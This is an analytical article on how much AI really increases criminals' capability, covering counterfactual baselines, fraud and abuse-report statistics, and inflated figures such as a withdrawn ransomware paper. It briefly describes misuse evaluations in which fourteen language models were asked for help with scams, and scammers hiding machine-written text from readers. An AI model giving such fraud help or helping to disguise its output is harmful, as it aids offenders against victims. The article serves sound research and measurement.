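# Does AI make criminals more capable? Illusory uplift, real uplift and how to tell them apart

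## What does it mean to say that AI raises criminal capability?

In discussions of AI and crime, "uplift" means the difference AI makes to what offenders can do. Police forces, AI companies and academic researchers have tried to estimate it since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and most of the cases they argue over are ordinary. For example, a fraudster posing as an investment adviser asks a chatbot to write his opening message to targets. A year earlier he would have copied a similar message from a template. He sends the new message to the same list of people, about as many reply, and he takes about as much money from them. He used AI in this fraud, but it made no obvious difference to what he could do.

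Real cases often look like this one. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraud networks, probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that the company had banned from ChatGPT. Most of them used the chatbot in familiar kinds of schemes, mainly to translate, write messages and produce social media content. One scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, also used it to organise schedules and allocate desks and dormitory places. To tell whether the chatbot made these people more capable, one would need to know what they would have done if it had not existed, and OpenAI cannot see that from what they typed.

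The point is less obvious with translation than with the template. A criminal who knows no Indonesian cannot keep up two weeks of conversation with an Indonesian victim by copying text. Whether the chatbot made him more capable depends on what else he had, which might be ordinary translation software, a bilingual colleague or nothing.

More exactly, uplift is the change in an offender's results that access to AI causes, compared with the same offender using the best other tools available to him. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI (the counterfactual), because the same fraudster cannot both have and lack the chatbot in the same week. Researchers therefore need a substitute, such as the control group in a randomised trial, which works without AI. A crime is AI-involved if the offender used AI in it, and AI-caused if it would not have succeeded without AI, or not at that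 scale. On the facts given, the fraudster with the template committed a crime that was AI-involved but not AI-caused.

Other writers use "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. RAND, an American research institute, counts any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) meant the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the term to compare one model with an earlier one, with no human involved. The word also suggests a gain, even when there is none. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who run "human uplift studies", experiments that compare people who have AI with people who do not, and they call the name a misnomer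 because some of these studies find no improvement. Uplift can even be negative, as when a fraudster spends a week repairing code that a chatbot wrote, although he could have rented a working tool on the first day.

### What the offender already had

A fraudster without a chatbot still has a search engine, old templates and, if he can pay, other people's help. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, point out that most cybercrime runs on ready-made services, website templates, code and fraud scripts that circulate in underground communities. Sellers in the cybercrime-as-a-service trade sell or rent these to customers who could not build them, often with technical support. Drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, the researchers found that low-skilled offenders got little out of AI coding tools compared with the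 scripts already available. A study comparing beginners who have a chatbot with beginners who have nothing would therefore overstate the chatbot's effect, because it would include work that the scripts could have done.

This is why assessments of AI misuse began to use the term "marginal risk". An early paper on the idea, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), asked how far openly released models raise the risk of misuse beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow. It found that past studies had mostly failed to assess this clearly. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the American standards agency NIST, tells AI developers to make the same comparison and adds that offenders may already have tools that serve them better.

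In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) used a baseline of this sort to test fourteen language models, the systems that underlie chatbots. They asked the models for help with romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft. One scale ran from 1 to 6, with 1 for a refusal and 2 for information no better than a basic web search. About two thirds of the responses (67.5%) scored 2 or lower. Experts calibrated the search baseline, but nobody ran searches for comparison. The baseline also left out templates and hired help, so a response could score above it and still be useless to someone who knew where to buy a finished kit.

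However, if "the best tools otherwise available" means the best tools on the market, the baseline will be too strong for most offenders. A beginner may not know that the kit exists, may not have the money for it, or may get cheated by the seller. The baseline should be the tools that this offender could and would have used. Price matters for the same reason. A chatbot may write no better than a hired translator but cost almost nothing. The messages wouldn't improve, but offenders might send many more of them, and people who could never have paid a translator might start.

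The right baseline also depends on the question. Measuring AI's overall effect on crime requires a comparison with a world without AI. A company deciding whether to release another model needs to compare against the world as it is, including older models. Each release can seem to add reassuringly little, even as the total effect grows large. If ten successive models each increase what offenders can do by 5% over the previous model, together they increase it by about 63%.

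### Four factors

Over any given period, the harm from a type of crime breaks down as follows:

harm = number of offenders × attempts per offender × success rate per attempt × loss per success

This breakdown is true by definition. Attempts per offender is total attempts divided by offenders, the success rate is total successes divided by total attempts, and so on, so multiplying the factors cancels everything except total loss. It forces anyone making a claim about AI to say which factor changed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the same four factors to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) to state espionage. They estimated each factor first assuming AI gave attackers negligible help, and then for AI at different levels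 of ability.

AI could raise the number of offenders by supplying a skill or a language that kept people out. It could also reduce that number if one person with good software can do the work of many scam workers. Attempts per offender is the most obvious candidate for an increase, since AI makes text so easy to produce. The success rate might rise because messages read better or fit their targets more closely, which Murray and colleagues call efficacy uplift. But people also use AI to protect themselves. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. Loss per success could grow if AI lets offenders target richer or better defended victims, or keep a victim paying for longer.

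In Murray and colleagues' estimates, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk across the nine scenarios. A panel of nine experts assessed one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts assessed the rest. The estimates are structured opinion about what AI would do, not drawn from observed AI-assisted crimes, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

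Suppose 100 fraudsters each send 1,000 messages a month, one message in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $500. They have 100 successes a month and cause $50,000 in losses. The fraudsters then start using AI, and each sends 2,000 messages a month. Email providers respond with stricter filters, which cut the success rate by 40%, to 0.6 per 1,000. The 200,000 messages now produce 120 successes and $60,000 in losses, so attempts have doubled while harm has risen by 20%. If the filters had halved the success rate, harm would not have changed, but anyone counting messages would still have reported a doubling.

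So far the example assumes that the providers tightened their filters because of AI. Suppose instead that they had planned the new filters years before and would have installed them anyway. Without AI, there would then have been 100,000 messages at the lower success rate, giving 60 successes and $30,000 in losses. AI therefore doubled the harm, although recorded losses rose by the same 20%. The attributable share, meaning the fraction of losses that would not have occurred without AI, is one sixth in the first version and one half in the second. The monthly totals can't be used to tell the two versions apart because they are the same in both. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common limits on the risk from AI models, therefore uses risk models that estimate the harm that would occur without AI separately from the harm that AI adds.

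In the first version of the example, AI accounts for 20 of the 120 successful frauds, but no investigator could say which 20, because every victim received the same kind of message. Investigators can often establish from an individual case file that a crime was AI-involved. But unless AI did something the offender plainly could not have done or bought otherwise, its causal role may be detectable only as a share of total crimes.

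### Whose capability, and who does the work

The same chatbot can add a great deal to one offender's capability and nothing to another's. Mai and colleagues wrote their test requests for three kinds of offender: a lone individual with limited technical skill, one who can program, and an organised group with specialised roles. The kind of offender made little difference to how usable the models' help was. Its effect in their statistical model spanned 0.35 units, compared with 4.82 for the choice of AI model. Since the models offered all three much the same help, any difference in uplift would have to come from what the offenders could already do and what they did with the answer.

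A novice, someone with little training in the relevant skill, has the most to learn from a chatbot and is also the least able to notice when it is wrong. Skilled offenders know what to ask for and can check what they get, so their gain is likely to be speed. Hughes and colleagues found that the people who used AI for the programming side of cybercrime were largely those who already had skills. An organised group can hire whatever skill it lacks, so AI saves it wages and time. These gains affect different terms of the identity. Uplift to novices mainly adds offenders, whereas uplift to an existing group adds attempts or increases the loss per victim. The models of Murray and colleagues suggested no general rule about which kind of offender gains most, since AI did not consistently favour weaker or stronger attackers.

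All of this concerns help given to a person, who reads the chatbot's draft, decides whether to send it and deals with the reply. That person's working hours limit the number of attempts. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps with little or no human direction, could remove that limit. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* lists persistent, large-scale criminal activity without human oversight as a concern. In *AI crime*, a short paper for the United Nations' crime research institute, Maras (2026) puts crimes committed "by the machine" in a separate category, which she treated in January 2026 as still to come.

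Intermediate cases already exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, in which an automated chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist and sent men on to a messaging app. There, human staff pressed the men for money, using ChatGPT to write and translate, along with some further automation. An experiment that gives people a chatbot and measures their performance would capture how ChatGPT helped the staff, but not what the automated receptionist contributed. The automation may not have been what made the scheme work, though. OpenAI thought targeted advertising was a key reason the men engaged, and it could not verify how much money the scammers took.

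### Errors in both directions

The evidence on uplift comes from fraud statistics, controlled trials, research on criminal forums, experiments with scam messages and reports of particular attacks. Each can show illusory uplift, an apparent gain that disappears with the right comparison, outcome measure or count.

The simplest way for this to happen is miscounting, which means treating every AI-involved crime as AI-caused or defining AI involvement too loosely. Maras notes that countries have no standard definitions or categories to prevent it. The wrong comparison sets an offender with AI against an offender with nothing, when the real alternative was a search engine or a rented tool. A proxy outcome, an easily measured result such as a quiz score or a click, can rise without any increase in the harm it stands for. A bottleneck at a stage of the crime that AI does not speed up can cancel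 the gain. A finding from *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) may be relevant here: discussion of AI on a darknet fraud forum was concentrated where members share knowledge and largely absent where they discuss laundering and attacks on banks. Mistaken self-assessment occurs when offenders or trial participants sincerely believe that AI helped them but their results do not bear this out.

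Researchers can also miss real uplift. Cases go uncounted when AI use is hidden, and some scammers hide it deliberately. OpenAI caught one group telling ChatGPT to remove the long dashes that readers had come to associate with machine-written text. A study may have too few participants to detect a gain, or members of its control group may secretly use AI. Even in a careful study, a finding of no uplift applies only to the model tested, and offenders may have moved on to a better one before the finding is published.

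The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that systematic data on how common and severe AI-enabled crimes are remain too limited for a confident estimate of how much AI adds to the overall risk. Records of individual incidents rarely specify which model the offender used, as Mai and colleagues observe, so it is hard to tell whether any given trial tested a comparable model.

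## What do fraud statistics show about AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first in the series with a section on AI. It lists 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all reported losses).

According to an appendix, IC3 gives each complaint a crime type, such as extortion or investment fraud, and can add a "descriptor" for the tool or medium involved. The AI descriptor means that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". IC3's analysts review complaints and apply these labels, but the FBI describes no check on whether the offender used AI. On that wording, the descriptor fits a complaint from a victim who writes that the caller's voice sounded cloned. It also fits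 one from a victim who paid for a fake trading program that supposedly ran on AI, even if the scheme used no AI. Similar sales pitches have reached the courts. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to a committee of Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, says the FTC has acted against companies that exaggerated how much money their AI products would make for customers.

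Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion from $16.6 billion in 2024. IC3 did not record the AI label before 2025, so nobody can tell how much of the $893 million in AI-labelled losses was new. Even if all of it was new and caused by AI, it would account for 21% of the increase. The rest would need another explanation, unless AI was also used in cases where nobody mentioned it.

*The Scam Economy* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, compares the two years by type of crime. Losses to investment fraud grew by 32%, or about $2.1 billion, nearly half of the total increase. Losses to government impersonation, in which the scammer poses as an official, nearly doubled, adding about $390 million. This was the fastest growth among the five costliest kinds of online fraud, yet only 260 of the 32,424 complaints about government impersonation carried the AI label,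 and those accounted for $7 million in losses. Some of the other victims may not have mentioned AI because they failed to recognise a cloned voice.

Loss figures over a longer period are not clear evidence of an AI effect either. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. Losses had doubled again by 2025, but that took three years, while the earlier and proportionally larger rise took two. The FTC's figures followed a similar pattern, rising from about $3 billion in 2020 to nearly $9 billion in 2022 and $15.9 billion in 2025. (IC3 passes its complaints to the FTC's database, so the two series overlap and should not be added together.) Neither series shows a sudden jump after 2022 that only AI could explain. Losses might have levelled off after 2022 without AI, in which case AI caused much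 of the later growth, but annual totals and a release date are not enough to determine that.

### Why AI-labelled losses are larger

The mean loss in an AI-labelled complaint was $39,946, about twice the $20,699 for all complaints. But the labelled complaints include a far larger share of investment fraud, which causes large losses whether or not AI is involved, so the difference does not show that AI makes a fraud twice as lucrative.

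| | AI-labelled complaints | All complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are investment fraud | 19.5% | 7.2% |
| Mean loss, investment fraud | $145,097 | $118,500 |
| Mean loss, everything else | $14,510 | $13,070 |
| Mean loss, overall | $39,946 | $20,699 |

If the labelled group kept its share of investment fraud but had the ordinary mean losses of $118,500 for investment fraud and $13,070 for other crimes, its mean loss would be about $33,600. The mix of crimes therefore accounts for about $12,900 of the $19,200 gap, or two thirds. Calculated the other way, with the group's own mean losses and the ordinary share of investment fraud, the mix accounts for 83% of the gap.

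The FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-labelled complaints, and the breakdown for all complaints is also incomplete. The calculation above assumes that none of the unlisted complaints were investment fraud, which may be wrong. Leaving them out of both groups makes little difference, since the mix of crime types then accounts for 71% of the gap.

That leaves perhaps a fifth to a third of the gap as a real difference. AI may help offenders take more from each victim. But the labelled investment frauds may also be of a kind that involves larger losses, since 34% of the labelled complaints involve cryptocurrency, compared with 18% of all complaints. People who have lost a great deal may also write longer accounts, with more chances to mention AI. The published tables are not enough to separate these explanations.

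### What victims notice

Surveys reach people who never complained to anyone. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. Six percent said that a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025. Including scams on other members of the household, Gallup had 472 cases, and in 12% of them (about 57) the respondent said that the scam involved AI or a deepfake (a faked video, image or voice). Gallup gives a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points for this group, but that applies to answers near 50%. For an answer of 12%, the margin is about 3.4 points, so the range is roughly 9% to 15%.

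Gallup's figure is more than five times the FBI's 2.2%, but the two do not contradict each other. Gallup asked everyone about AI as one item on a list, while the FBI applies its AI label only if the complaint mentions AI. Gallup also asked only about scams that had succeeded, while IC3's total includes harassment, data breaches and fraudulent messages that cost the recipient nothing.

Both figures depend on what victims could see. The label appears on 6.0% of investment fraud complaints but only 0.5% of those about business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose by email as an executive or supplier and redirect a payment. The FBI lists writing such emails as a use for chatbots, but the employee who receives one may see no sign that AI wrote it. Investment scams, by contrast, often use fake videos of celebrities, which victims may later recognise as fakes. The difference between the two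 percentages is therefore weak evidence about where offenders use AI most. In Gallup's survey, 40% of scams involved a website that collected personal or financial information, and victims cannot tell whether the scammer built such a site with AI.

Victims can also think AI was used when it wasn't. Gallup let respondents judge for themselves and warns that AI is difficult to detect. A fluent message from a stranger may now look as if a chatbot wrote it even if a person did, and a bad phone line can make a human voice sound synthetic. As news coverage of deepfakes grows, more victims will probably suspect one, whether or not offenders use them more. The fake trading program also adds to the FBI's count, even though the victim made no error.

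Missed cases are probably the larger of the two errors, because much of the AI use that OpenAI found in scam centres was translation, drafting and office work, which victims would not notice. But nobody has measured either error. The FBI goes too far when it takes the gap between AI-labelled investment fraud ($632 million) and all investment fraud (over $8 billion) to demonstrate that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap would be just as wide if victims had spotted every use of AI and most of the scammers had used none.

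The City of London Police, who lead on fraud nationally in Britain, recorded 193 reports in 2024–25 in which the victim identified AI as a factor, and 956 in 2025–26, an increase of 395%. Associated losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. These numbers are small beside fraud as a whole. In *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026), the same force counted 34,673 reports and £879.8 million in losses from investment fraud alone. Some of the increase in AI reports may come from victims' greater readiness to suspect AI, or from a change of reporting system, since Britain replaced Action Fraud with Report Fraud in December 2025, partway through the second period. The police say that more fraud is not the only reason investment fraud reports rose by 31%, and the same caution seems wise for the AI figures.

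### The frauds that nobody reports

Most victims never tell a federal agency. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement and 55% to a bank or other financial institution. The FTC cites an older finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints.

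To correct for underreporting, the Consumer Federation of America multiplies every FBI figure by 7.1, based on a 14% reporting rate from a 2017 government survey. This raises AI-labelled losses from $893 million to $6.3 billion. The FTC's reporting rate of 4.8% would raise them to $18.6 billion. The choice of rate greatly changes the dollar amounts but not AI's share of losses, because all losses grow by the same factor. On the Federation's figures, AI still accounts for 4.3% of losses, which now total $148 billion. Multiplying also preserves every mistake in the original labelling, including any fake trading programs counted as AI.

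Victims report large losses more often than small ones. Gallup found that 3% of scams costing less than $125 reached federal authorities, compared with 20% of those costing $2,000 or more. Multiplying reported losses by the ratio of all victims to those who reported will therefore exaggerate the money lost.

Gallup estimated the total more directly, by multiplying the proportion of adults who had lost money (5.8%) by the adult population and the mean loss ($4,371), which gives about $68 billion for 2025. The $16 billion reported to the FTC is about 24% of that, although only 13% of scams reached a federal agency. But a few very large losses strongly affect any such mean, and Gallup's 95% confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. The FTC (2025) found that among older Americans who reported a loss in 2024, the 5% who lost more than $100,000 accounted for 68% of the money. The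 agency estimates the true cost of fraud to older adults that year at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, and says that under-reporting of high losses is poorly understood.

Survey figures also depend on who counts as a victim. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) analyses a survey in which 33% of American adults had experienced a scam in the previous year. That is over five times Gallup's 6%, which included only people who had been deceived into losing money. Unrecovered losses in 2024 were estimated from the Aspen report's survey at $42.7 billion or more, which is within Gallup's interval for 2025.

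Victims of AI-assisted fraud may not report it at the same rate as other victims. Complaint data will miss most of AI's effect if AI mostly helps offenders run many small scams, but will overstate its part in fraud as a whole if it mostly helps with elaborate investment frauds. No multiplier can correct for this without separate reporting rates for the two groups of victims, and none of these surveys provides them.

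### From AI-involved to AI-caused

Even a perfect count of AI-involved fraud would leave open how much of it AI caused. A rough estimate needs two numbers. Let p be the share of successful frauds that involved AI. Let RR be the success ratio, meaning the chance that an attempt succeeds with AI divided by the chance that the same attempt would have succeeded without it. Then:

attributable share = p × (RR − 1) / RR

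At Gallup's figure of 12% for p, 120 of every 1,000 successful frauds involve AI. If AI makes an attempt one and a half times as likely to succeed, 120 / 1.5 = 80 of those 120 would have succeeded without it. AI would then have caused the other 40, so the attributable share is 4%. Gallup's range of 9% to 15% for p would give between 3% and 5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate what share of disease cases would not have occurred without an exposure such as smoking.

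Now suppose that victims miss most uses of AI and that the true p is 50%. With the same success ratio, 500 of the 1,000 frauds involved AI, about 333 would have succeeded anyway, and the attributable share is 17%. The 50% is an assumption, as is the ratio of 1.5, which would have to come from experiments on scam messages. The results for other values are as follows:

| Share of successful frauds involving AI (p) | RR = 1.1 | RR = 1.5 | RR = 3 |
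|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 90% | 8% | 30% | 60% |

The attributable share cannot exceed p, since AI cannot have caused a fraud in which it played no part. If Gallup's respondents were right about their own cases, AI caused at most about 12% of successful scams, however persuasive it is. But if RR is 1, the share is zero even when every fraud involves AI, and if RR is below 1, the share is negative.

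It is also a mistake to raise p without changing RR, because a broader definition of AI involvement will usually bring in more trivial uses and so lower the average RR. The cases that victims notice, such as a cloned voice or a fake video, may well be the ones in which AI helped most. Hidden cases include fraudsters using a chatbot to reword a template. Suppose that RR is 1.5 for the visible 12% of frauds but only 1.1 for a hidden 38%. The two groups contribute 4% and 3.5%, so the attributable share is about 7.5%. That is less than half of the 17% above, even though p is 50% in both calculations.

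The formula also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts, although AI may increase it. Replacing RR with the ratio of total successes with AI to total successes without it accounts for this. That ratio is the ratio of attempts multiplied by the success ratio. If AI doubles the number of attempts and the success ratio is 1.5, the combined ratio is 3. The attributable share then rises from 4% to 8% if p is 12%, and from 17% to 33% if p is 50%.

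The formula also assumes that RR compares the same offender, with the same targets, with and without AI. If more skilled fraudsters are more likely to use AI, a simple comparison of users and non-users will attribute the effect of their skill to AI. Another assumption is that AI-assisted frauds do not displace other frauds. If someone loses his savings to a deepfake in March but would otherwise have lost them to an ordinary telephone scam in June, AI changed which criminal got the money without adding to total losses.

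The calculation so far gives every fraud equal weight. It can be applied to money by redefining p as the share of losses in AI-involved cases and RR as the ratio of money taken with AI to money taken without it. For the FBI's data, p is 4.3% if one accepts the label. A ratio of 1.5 would then make AI responsible for a third of the $893 million lost in those cases, or about $298 million, which is 1.4% of all reported losses. But complaint records can't be used to choose the ratio, because they include so few failed attempts. Four in ten American adults told Gallup that scammers try to reach them at least once a day, and almost none of those attempts are recorded.

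## How do figures on AI crime become inflated?

Companies that sell fraud detection record failed attempts, because their software screens applications and payments before any money moves. They also publish some of the most dramatic figures on AI crime. In May 2026 Socure, an American company that checks identities for banks and other businesses, announced "an 8,000% increase in AI-driven fraud attacks over the past year alone" in a press release about two executive appointments.

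### Large percentages from small numbers

An increase of 8,000% multiplies the starting number by 81, so 10 attacks become 810 and 100,000 become 8.1 million. Socure did not give its starting number. A second Socure release, about the company's place on a list of fast-growing firms, dates the rise to 2025 and calls the attacks "AI-based". In July, the company's president, Matthew Thompson, used the same percentage for "AI-accelerated fraud" in *The surge in AI-driven fraud requires coordinated global defense*. None of the three documents gives a count or explains how Socure decides that an attack involved AI. Socure's March data report, *Fraudsters are Changing Playbooks* (2026), does not contain the figure, and outsiders cannot work out the absolute numbers from any of these documents.

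The March report shows how easily such a percentage could arise. In one campaign in May and June 2025, fraudsters bought 340 internet domains, built 24,148 false identities and submitted 35,894 applications. Suppose Socure had counted 450 AI-assisted applications in one year, and another 450 plus this campaign in the next. The count would have risen by about 8,000%, all from a single group of offenders. Yet 35,894 is less than 0.1% of the 40 million fraudulent or high-risk applications in the report.

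Some large percentages measure something other than crime. Computer Weekly described a "staggering" 450% rise in traffic from AI agents during 2025, in an article that opened with the weaponisation of AI. Ordinary customers can also use agents, for example to shop, so a rise in agent traffic does not necessarily mean a rise in fraud. The data came from LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026), which analysed more than 116 billion online transactions from that year. Fraud attacks grew by 8% over the same period.

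Growth rates can also mislead when a fast-growing category is much smaller than the one it is compared with. *AI and Payments Fraud*, from the American bank BNY, repeats a figure of 1,210% growth in AI-enabled fraud during 2025, against 195% for traditional fraud. Suppose AI-enabled fraud made up 1 in every 100 cases in January. By December, that one case would have become about 13, and the other 99 about 292. Traditional fraud would have accounted for 94% of the additional cases, although AI-enabled fraud grew about six times as fast.

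Growth from a small base can still matter. In *Deepfake Fraud Explodes 2,000% In Three Years*, Tom Quinn relates that the identity-checking company Signicat reported a 2,137% rise in fraud attempts using deepfakes over three years, to one fraud case in 15. If the total number of cases did not change, the starting level was about one in 340. One case in 15 would matter whatever the growth rate, but the research drew on a survey of more than 1,200 people who make decisions about fraud in companies, so the figures may partly reflect managers' impressions.

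### The withdrawn ransomware paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of ransomware attacks to criminals who use AI. In these attacks, criminals typically lock an organisation's files and demand payment to release them. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

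The percentage is 2,272 attacks divided by 2,811. The 2,272 are all the attacks the paper records in 2024 for eight groups, including LockBit (815) and RansomHub (548). The researchers classed each group as AI-enabled and then counted all of its attacks, without evidence about individual attacks.

The evidence cited about the groups was also thin. In the list behind the total of 2,811 attacks, the footnotes for four groups, responsible for 1,707 of the attacks, cite general overviews from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The footnote for Akira, with 314 attacks, cites a web page about AI-driven attacks that the group was "poised to unleash" in 2025. FunkSec, with 74 attacks (2.6% of the total), is the only group for which the cited source's title describes the group as already using AI.

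The figure of 2,811 equals the 2024 attack total for the ten groups in a later table, which the paper presents as the top ten "AI-associated" groups, so it is not a count of all ransomware attacks either. The list of eight groups leaves out two of those ten, Play and Medusa, which had 539 attacks between them. The 80% is therefore the eight groups' share of attacks by ten groups that all supposedly used AI. It could not have measured AI's share of ransomware even if every classification had been right.

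The wording also became stronger as the figure was repeated. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but its summary describes 80% of them as driven by AI. Cam Sivesind (September 2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The original paper also claims a rise of over 1,000% in AI-generated phishing emails since 2022, but it cites a security company's press release whose headline figure is for all phishing emails.

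Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, objected that the paper had no evidence for describing almost every major group as using AI, and that the description was untrue. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan then replaced the paper with a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". The school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Michael Siegel replied that a new version was on its way, and said the paper's main points were the growing use of AI in ransomware, the need to measure it and the steps companies can take to prepare. Those points could all be true even if the 80% figure is wrong. The real share remains unknown, and the withdrawal is not evidence that it is low.

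### A million reports from one company

American online companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The tipline received 67,000 reports marked as AI-related in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. The *New York Times* wrote that AI-generated images were flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that such material had proliferated.

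Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, which followed a Bloomberg investigation in January 2026, explains that Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 "AI-related" reports. Amazon was scanning its AI training data for known abuse images of real victims, and it said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the "AI-related" reports therefore involved no AI-generated images. The reporting form had a single box labelled "Generative AI", which companies ticked for newly generated images, for text prompts requesting them, and for old photographs in training data. Amazon also said that it had set its matching threshold to be over-inclusive, which produced a high percentage of false positives, so many of the reports may not have involved abuse material at all.

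NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working on a more detailed reporting system, but that reports could only be as good as the information companies chose to give. Amazon's reports included neither the files nor their digital fingerprints. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes a statement in which Amazon said it had told NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make the reports actionable.

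NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the full year's total of more than 1.5 million AI-linked reports:

| Type of report, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate material from uploaded images and text prompts | over 30,000 |
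| Abuse material in AI training data, apart from Amazon's reports | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming through chat | 3,000 |

These categories do not cover roughly 70,000 of the reports. Still, about 182,000 reports concern users suspected of making, possessing, altering or trying to make abuse material with AI. Pfefferkorn's conclusion in January that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated material was right about what Amazon's reports could show, but it should not be applied to AI-assisted abuse in general. Excluding Amazon's reports, about 400,000 AI-linked reports remain for 2025, six times the 2024 total from all companies.

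Part of that sixfold rise may also come from changes in reporting, since a third of the remaining reports do not show how anyone used AI. NCMEC gives no matching breakdown for 2024, so the 7,000 reports of generated material do not show a trend. The reports also leave out anyone who makes images on a private computer and never uploads them.

A change in reporting can also correct an undercount. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a new law widened what they had to report. NCMEC considers the larger number a more realistic picture of trafficking that was already happening.

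### Counting AI-written phishing with a detector

Researchers can also count AI crime using software that classifies text as human-written or machine-written. Suppose a researcher runs such a detector on 10,000 phishing emails, of which AI wrote 5%. The detector correctly flags 80% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. It will flag 400 of the 500 emails that AI wrote and 475 of the 9,500 that people wrote. Of these 875 flags, 54% are wrong, but the researcher counts them all and reports that AI wrote 8.75% of phishing emails.

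If the error rates are known, the researcher can correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 5%. But the answer depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the detector flags 8% of human-written emails rather than 5%, the same 8.75% corresponds to a true share of only about 1%. One way to estimate the false alarm rate is to run the detector on phishing emails from before ChatGPT's release, when nearly every flag would be a false alarm. But the rate may be different now if fraudsters' own writing has changed since then.

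A detector with these error rates overcounts AI-written phishing emails when their true share is below 20% and undercounts them when it is above 20%. If AI wrote 60% of phishing emails, the detector would flag 50%. It also understates growth. If the true share doubles from 5% to 10%, the flagged share rises by only 43%, from 8.75% to 12.5%.

Even a perfect detector would measure only p, the share of cases involving AI, not the success ratio. If AI's share of all email rises because office workers, advertisers and fraudsters have adopted the same writing tools, that is diffusion, and the number of victims may not have changed.

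### Who benefits from which number

Security companies gain customers when businesses fear AI fraud. Biometric Update's *AI fraud surge drives Socure ARR past $340M as IDV demand expands* reports that Socure's new recurring revenue grew by 62% in the first quarter of 2026. Thompson planned to expand in sectors where, in his words, "AI-driven fraud poses existential risk". The ransomware paper recommended AI-powered risk management, and half of its authors worked for a company that sold risk-management software.

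A figure from a vendor with a commercial motive can still be accurate, and some vendors publish details that weaken their own headlines. Sumsub, which also sells identity checks, reported that AI-assisted forgeries made up 2% of the fake documents it detected in 2025, up from almost none. According to Fintech News Switzerland, Sumsub called the growth alarming but acknowledged that AI-enabled fraud was still a small share of the total.

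A more serious problem arises when any change in the number of fraud attempts can be attributed to AI. The World Economic Forum (2025), drawing on Sumsub's data, describes falling volumes of identity fraud and attributes the growing complexity of attacks to AI. TransUnion's *As AI-Driven Fraud Grows More Sophisticated, Advanced Digital Defense Becomes Essential* (2026) also found a lower rate of suspected fraud but higher losses, and took the fall as a possible sign of AI use. Offenders may be making fewer and better attempts. But if both a rise and a fall in attempts count as evidence of AI, the number of attempts cannot be used to test whether AI is making offenders more capable.

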